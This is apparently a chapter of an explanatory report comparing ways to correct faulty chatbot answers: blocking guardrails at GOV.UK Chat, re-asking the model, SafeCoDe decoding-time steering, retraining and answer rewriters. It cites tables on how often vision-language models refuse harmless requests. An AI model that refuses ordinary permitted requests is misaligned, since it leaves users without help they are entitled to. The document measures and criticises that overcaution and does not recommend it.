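GOV.UK Chat's developers chose to block faulty answers. Their decision record of 9 July 2024, *Output guardrails* (2024), explains that testers trying to provoke bad answers had exposed problems that the team did not believe it could solve by changing the model's instructions. The team considered three designs, none of which edited the answer:

| Design | Advantages listed | Drawbacks listed |
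|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slower, costlier and more likely to hit usage limits |
| One call covering all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and a complex prompt might fail |
| A specially trained model | Accurate and tailored | Needs a large training set and retraining |

The team chose to check each answer with a single call to GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. Early tests had shown good accuracy. If an answer failed the check, the user would see a standard message and would not learn which rule the answer had broken.

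According to the record, false positives were a particular concern because blocking good answers would make the service less useful. The team accepted that some bad answers would get through during a closed pilot. Blocking an answer is easier to justify here, where the user can still read the government's published guidance, than it would be if the user had just taken too many tablets.

### Asking the upstream model again

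An operator can also send a faulty answer back and ask the upstream model for another. The new answer is the model's own, so the conversation history matches what the user read. But generating another answer takes longer, and the operator needs a way to tell which answer is acceptable.

Better instructions may make a rewriter unnecessary. In Jiang and colleagues' study of AI agents' reports, telling the model what a reply had to contain cut the failure rate from 0.52 to 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the rewriter. These instructions also reduced errors and omissions. Telling the model only who would read the reply did not help. With the detailed requirements, an open-weight model produced at least one usable reply within sixteen attempts in almost every case. Sixteen attempts would be too slow and expensive for most products, but the result suggests that the model could often write a clear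 reply but did not do so reliably.

Instructions about tone can also affect a model's judgements. Isley and colleagues measured whether models assigned less blame when a user told a story in the first person than when a neutral narrator told it. A score of 0.5 means the perspective made no difference, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

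When each model instead answered first and then rewrote its answer to be more receptive, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50. Both models became much more receptive without changing their judgements in the user's favour. This is good evidence for separating the decision from the wording, but not for using a separate rewriter, because each model rewrote its own answer.

### Steering the model as it writes

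Steering changes the probabilities of the upstream model's next words as it writes. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their own steering method, SafeCoDe, with a rewriter. They used models that answer questions about images, where the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on the image. "How do I run faster?" is harmless from someone in a park but dangerous from someone beside a cliff.

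Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score. SafeCoDe calculates these scores once with the real image and once with a version obscured by random noise. It subtracts part of the second set from the first, which favours words that depend on what the image shows. A judge model, GPT-4o in the main tests, also decides whether the request is safe in that setting. For a token that typically begins a refusal, such as "sorry", the new score is

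*z*<sub>new</sub> = *z*<sub>image</sub> − 0.3*z*<sub>noise</sub> ± 1

SafeCoDe adds 1 if the judge finds the request unsafe and subtracts 1 if the judge finds it safe. Adding 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. SafeCoDe does this only for the first few tokens, because a model usually commits to answering or refusing at the start.

For comparison, the team had GPT-4o rewrite finished answers. It received the image, the question and the answer, with instructions to keep a safe answer and turn an unsafe one into a refusal or a safer alternative. A third method blocked answers that the upstream model itself judged harmful. One test measured how often the models correctly decided whether to help, and a model that always helps would score about 50%. The other measured how often they refused harmless requests:

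| Safeguard | Correct decisions, LLaVA-1.6-7B | Correct decisions, Qwen3-VL-32B | Harmless requests refused, LLaVA-1.6-7B | Harmless requests refused, Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.76% | 53.39% | 7.33% | 23.67% |
| Blocking | 49.70% | 53.13% | 19.00% | 11.00% |
| GPT-4o rewriter | 66.10% | 60.75% | 7.10% | 18.40% |
| SafeCoDe | 74.08% | 64.96% | 6.00% | 6.33% |

The rewriter made both models safer, but SafeCoDe did better on both tests. Both methods had GPT-4o's help, so that help alone does not explain SafeCoDe's lead. When Qwen3 acted as its own judge, SafeCoDe still made 62.99% of decisions correctly and refused 7.67% of harmless requests.

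The researchers were testing their own method, and some details may have favoured it. They told the rewriter to keep safe answers, which include unnecessary refusals. This could explain much of the gap in refusals for Qwen3. The researchers also identified refusals by looking for set phrases, and SafeCoDe raises or lowers the probability of those same phrases. A rewriter that offered a safer alternative without saying "sorry" might have received no credit.

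The results for blocking are harder to interpret. Blocking relied on the upstream model's judgement, while the rewriter relied on GPT-4o's, so the table doesn't show that rewriting beats blocking in general. A filter that only blocks answers also can't reduce refusals, so the drop in Qwen3's refusal rate from 23.67% to 11.00% must have another cause.

SafeCoDe needs the upstream model's token scores, so most operators that rent a closed model can't use it. The judge made answers 15% to 24% slower in tests with Qwen3. SafeCoDe mainly controls whether a model refuses, so it couldn't put a leaflet into plain language. Liu and colleagues note that its refusals can still be curt.

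### Retraining the upstream model

Retraining can remove a fault at its source and adds no delay to each answer. The SafeCoDe team retrained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on general safety examples, which took about eight hours on one graphics card. Correct decisions rose from 52.29% to 56.80%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 5.02% to 8.40%. With SafeCoDe, the same model made correct decisions 62.23% of the time and refused 3.67% of harmless requests. The team did not test a rewriter on this model, and retraining might have worked better with examples closer to the test.

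Retraining makes most sense for a common and stable fault in a model the operator controls. The operator must then retest the whole model, because the training may have changed its behaviour on unrelated questions. The operator must also repeat the retraining and testing when moving to a new upstream model.

### When a rewriter is the better choice

An operator should first try clearer instructions to the upstream model, since they take little effort and add no component that could damage a good answer. A rewriter is worth testing if the instructions don't work well enough, or if they improve the wording but change the advice. It is also reasonable when the operator can neither retrain nor steer the upstream model, and when users would be worse off with no answer than with an edited one.

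The faults a rewriter corrects also have to be common enough to justify the risk of using it. In Isley and colleagues' study, people compared receptive rewrites with the originals. They rated rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, but rewrites of AI answers only 0.13 points higher. The AI answers were already more receptive, so there was less to improve. An operator whose upstream model is already polite would gain little from a tone rewriter and would still risk its errors.

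The rewriter must be able to detect the fault from the text it receives, and the operator must be able to check whatever the rewriter is not allowed to change. A rewriter that removes insults from a shop chatbot's replies meets both conditions fairly easily, but one that corrects medicine doses without access to the leaflet meets neither.

The pharmacy chain would probably do best to start by asking the upstream model for plain language and inserting pharmacist-approved warnings. If customers still struggle with the answers, it could add a rewriter for the text around those warnings, with the numbers locked and the original answer as the fallback. It should keep the rewriter only if tests on real questions show that customers understand more and that the rewrites preserve doses, conditions and advice.
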